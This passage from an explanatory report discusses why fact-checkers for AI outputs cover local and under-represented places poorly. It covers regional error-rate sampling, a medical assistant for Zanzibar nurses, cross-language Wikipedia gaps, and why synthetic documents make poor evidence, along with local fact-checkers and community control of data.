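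Small groups are the hardest to serve because a developer needs enough labelled examples to establish an error rate. Even if a checker makes no mistakes on the claims it accepts from a region, the developer needs 59 of those claims to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%, since 0.95ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at n = 59. To have the same confidence about 50 regions at once, dividing the 5% risk equally among them, the developer needs 135 claims from each, or 6,750 in total, and more if the checker makes any mistakes. People who know each region would have to label the claims, because the available documents aren't enough to verify them. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) notes that where a group has few examples, the method compensates for the uncertainty by setting a stricter threshold, so it keeps fewer claims.

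In the example of the invented city and district, most abstentions concern the district. Suppose a developer wants at least 95% of the claims that reach users to be true. The checker can pass the 724 supported claims about the city and the 324 about the district, because nearly all of them are true. It must withhold the other 276 claims about the city and 676 about the district. Users get the same protection from false claims about both places, but 71% of the withheld claims concern the district, and 480 of those 676 are true.

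When a system withholds an answer, a person may have to decide the case without help. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can widen existing differences between groups. The developer could instead show a claim about market days with a note that no document confirms it. The user then gets the information and knows to ask someone before driving to the market.

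### A medical assistant for Zanzibar

Adding documents avoids this trade-off where suitable documents exist. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, where internet access is unreliable and many of the nurses who deliver babies lack midwifery training to international standards. The assistant runs entirely on an Android device. It compares a question with 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents, picks the three closest, and has a small language model write an answer with citations. The first prototype had only eight documents. The larger collection includes guidance from the World Health Organization and British medical bodies, handbooks for clinics with few resources, and national standards and training material from Tanzania and Zanzibar.

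To test coverage, Ren used 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya and pooled the top 20 passages from seven search methods for each one. The collection had a passage with at least some useful content for 96.5% of the cases, and a passage with complete and specific content for 89.4%. About 11 cases therefore had nothing useful, and another 22 had only partial material.

Most of the remaining failures seemed to come from the language model that writes the answers. Its answers contained 27.9% of the facts experts considered essential with the retrieved passages and 32.8% without them. A better search program found more relevant passages but did not improve the answers. New instructions, however, doubled the share of essential facts and cut the proportion of answers that merely told the user to see a doctor from 33% to 3%.

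But the search was not as good as the coverage figures suggest. A nurse gets three passages from one search method, not the best of seven, and on the Kenyan queries those three averaged only 2.13 out of 6 for relevance. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When a question described a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the search retrieved a section on treatment, and the assistant named specific drugs. When the same question used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the search retrieved a definition and a student exercise, and the assistant advised only "an antiemetic". Ren concludes that the quality of the collection matters as much as the model's ability to use it.

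Ren also tried to detect poor searches using the similarity score that the search already produces. The score ranked a relevant passage above an irrelevant one 72% of the time, which was too unreliable for a cut-off. The strictest cut-off tested kept 24% of the fully relevant passages, and most of the passages it kept were still not fully relevant. This supports using a separate sufficiency test like the one in RINSE.

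The high coverage is encouraging, although no study has yet had nurses in Zanzibar use the assistant at work, language models did the grading, and everything is in English while most people there speak Swahili. Coverage was high largely because childbirth is much the same everywhere, so a guideline written in Geneva can answer a question from Kenya. Documents from Geneva won't cover local facts, such as which days a cattle market is held.

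### Other language editions

Some local facts already appear on a page in another language. *WikiGap* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that shows readers of English Wikipedia facts that appear only in the French, Russian or Chinese edition. The program splits each article into single facts, finds the three English facts most similar to each foreign one, and uses a language model to check whether the English text already implies the foreign fact. If it doesn't, the extension shows a translation with a link to the original sentence.

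In one study, 21 people answered quiz questions about national dishes with and without the extension. With it, accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the average time fell from about 21 minutes to 12. The researchers wrote the quiz from facts that the extension displays, so the result shows that the extension makes those facts easier to find, but not how many useful facts it would offer in everyday reading.

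A checker could use the same method to search for support in other editions, but how much it would find depends on the subject. The three editions had 147 facts about Wiener schnitzel that the English article lacked, but only 32 about injera, the Ethiopian flatbread. The extension did not include the Amharic edition, which might have the most about injera. One participant likewise wanted to see what the Tagalog edition had on Philippine adobo.

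### Statistics and old records

A census covers every village in a country, including those that no journalist visits, so official statistics cover places more evenly than most sources. But they answer only a narrow set of questions, such as how many people live in a town and how many have piped water, and they can be badly out of date. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, held a census in 1984 and then went decades without another.

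Ordinary web search is a poor way to get figures from such tables. Even with search, GPT-4.1 failed most of the numerical questions in *LocalBench*, although official statistics contain the answers. A checker that can query a statistical office's database directly should do better, because it can look up one town and one year instead of relying on a search to return the right page.

Scanning old records can add the kinds of facts that statistics leave out. The thinly documented town had a confirmation rate of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.22. If the council scans its newsletters and by-laws, raising coverage from 0.5 to 0.8, the confirmation rate rises to 0.35, assuming the new documents are as hard to find as the old ones. If the developer also loads the whole archive into the checker's own index, the second factor becomes 1 and the rate reaches 0.43. The checker would still fail to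 confirm more than half of the true claims, mainly because of poor retrieval, so scanning needs to be combined with better search.

### Finding gaps from what users ask

Nobody can scan everything, so it helps to know which documents people need most. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, worked this out for a mental-health website in Singapore with 387 articles. They sorted the articles and 978 posts from an online forum into 368 narrow topics and calculated how far demand exceeded supply:

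gap = [log(1 + posts) ÷ log(1 + posts on the most popular topic)] × [log((all articles + 1) ÷ (articles on the topic + 1))]^1.5

The first part grows with the number of people asking, and the second grows as the number of articles falls. Suppose the most popular topic has 40 posts and nine articles. Using natural logarithms, its gap is 7.0. A topic with only ten posts but no articles has a gap of 9.4, so it ranks higher. Chan and colleagues averaged the gap with a second score for how useful the existing articles were to the people who had asked.

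They then added articles in proportion to the gaps and compared this with adding articles at random. The table shows how many articles they had to add with each method before the search results were about 95% as useful as those from a reference collection of 8,027 articles.

| Search method | Articles added by gap | Articles added at random |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten queries | 162 | 898 |
| Reranking | 288 | 1,230 |
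| Search by section | 288 | 1,560 |
| Basic search | 1,230 | 2,954 |

These savings are probably overstated, because GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly all of the added articles, chose which ones to add and judged how useful the results were. The gap formula doesn't depend on any of this, though, and a developer could apply it to questions from a particular region.

Developers should base such a list on users' questions rather than on the claims the checker failed to confirm. Some of those claims are false, and an archivist working from them could spend weeks looking for a market the model had invented. Users' questions are an imperfect guide too, because people who have never had a useful answer about their town may have stopped asking.

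### Why synthetic documents are not evidence

Chan and colleagues used synthetic articles to test how a larger collection would perform. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of them from only the titles, headings and lengths of real web pages, so the facts had to come largely from the model's memory. This is acceptable in an experiment on search, but using such articles as evidence would allow a model's outputs to be checked against its own guesses.

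Suppose a developer fills the gaps in coverage of the invented district with articles written by the model under test, and the articles repeat 60% of the unsupported claims, true and false alike. The checker now finds support for 608 true claims instead of 320, and for about 122 false ones instead of 4. The measured factuality score rises from 32% to 73%, although the model is no more accurate than before. The chance that a supported claim is true falls from 98.8% to 83%.

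Using a different model to write the articles helps only a little, because models learn from much the same text and tend to make similar mistakes. A synthetic page can still be useful as a translation, summary or index of a real source if it links to the original and the checker counts the two as one source. It can also be a draft that shows a local writer what is missing.

### People who know the place

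Someone who lives in a town can check a claim about its Thursday cattle market by going there. Local fact-checkers can also phone the council, read newspapers that exist only in print, and recognise a village under its different spellings. Organisations such as Africa Check, founded in Johannesburg in 2012, and Chequeado, in Buenos Aires, do this kind of work and publish the results, so automated checkers can find them the next time a claim is checked.

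There are far too few fact-checkers to check everything that models write. The worldwide estimate given earlier works out to about five fact-checks a week per organisation, and fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading widely. If each claim takes 15 minutes to settle by telephone, one person would need about a month of full-time work to settle the 676 withheld claims about the district.

Money is also short. Meta had paid many fact-checkers to review posts on its platforms, but it ended that programme in the United States in 2025. That year the American government also cut much of its foreign aid, some of which had supported independent media abroad. Organisations that depended on either source had to find other income or do less in 2026.

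Local people may help more by supplying samples of true facts than by checking single claims. If residents supplied 100 true facts about a district and the checker confirmed 40 of them, the developer would know that it confirms roughly 30% to 50% of true claims about that district. The developer could use this range to correct the district's factuality score and to judge how strongly an "unsupported" verdict suggests that a claim is false. Residents could also label the claims needed to set regional thresholds.

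A resident's statement becomes usable evidence when someone records who made it, when they made it, and how they know. Residents can be wrong or have an interest in the answer. A council officer may be entirely reliable about which day the market is held but less reliable about whether it is the largest in the district.

### Who owns community knowledge

People may also lose control of their knowledge after it is recorded. Copyright protects a recording or a written text, but generally not the facts in it, and it rarely gives a community rights over a story its members have told for generations. Once such a story is on an open website, companies can copy it into their training data without asking anyone.

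The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, state that Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have authority over how others use it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has put this into practice with its archive of Māori-language recordings. It built its own speech-recognition tools instead of giving the recordings to large technology companies, and its licence terms require the data to benefit Māori.

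Such control can conflict with the aim of filling every gap in the evidence pool. A community may be happy to publicise its market days but not the location of a burial site. If a checker returns "not enough evidence" about the burial site, it is working as the community would wish. For material between these extremes, an archive could let checkers search and cite its records without allowing developers to copy the collection or train on it. Running this service would cost the archive money, so developers who use it should expect to pay.
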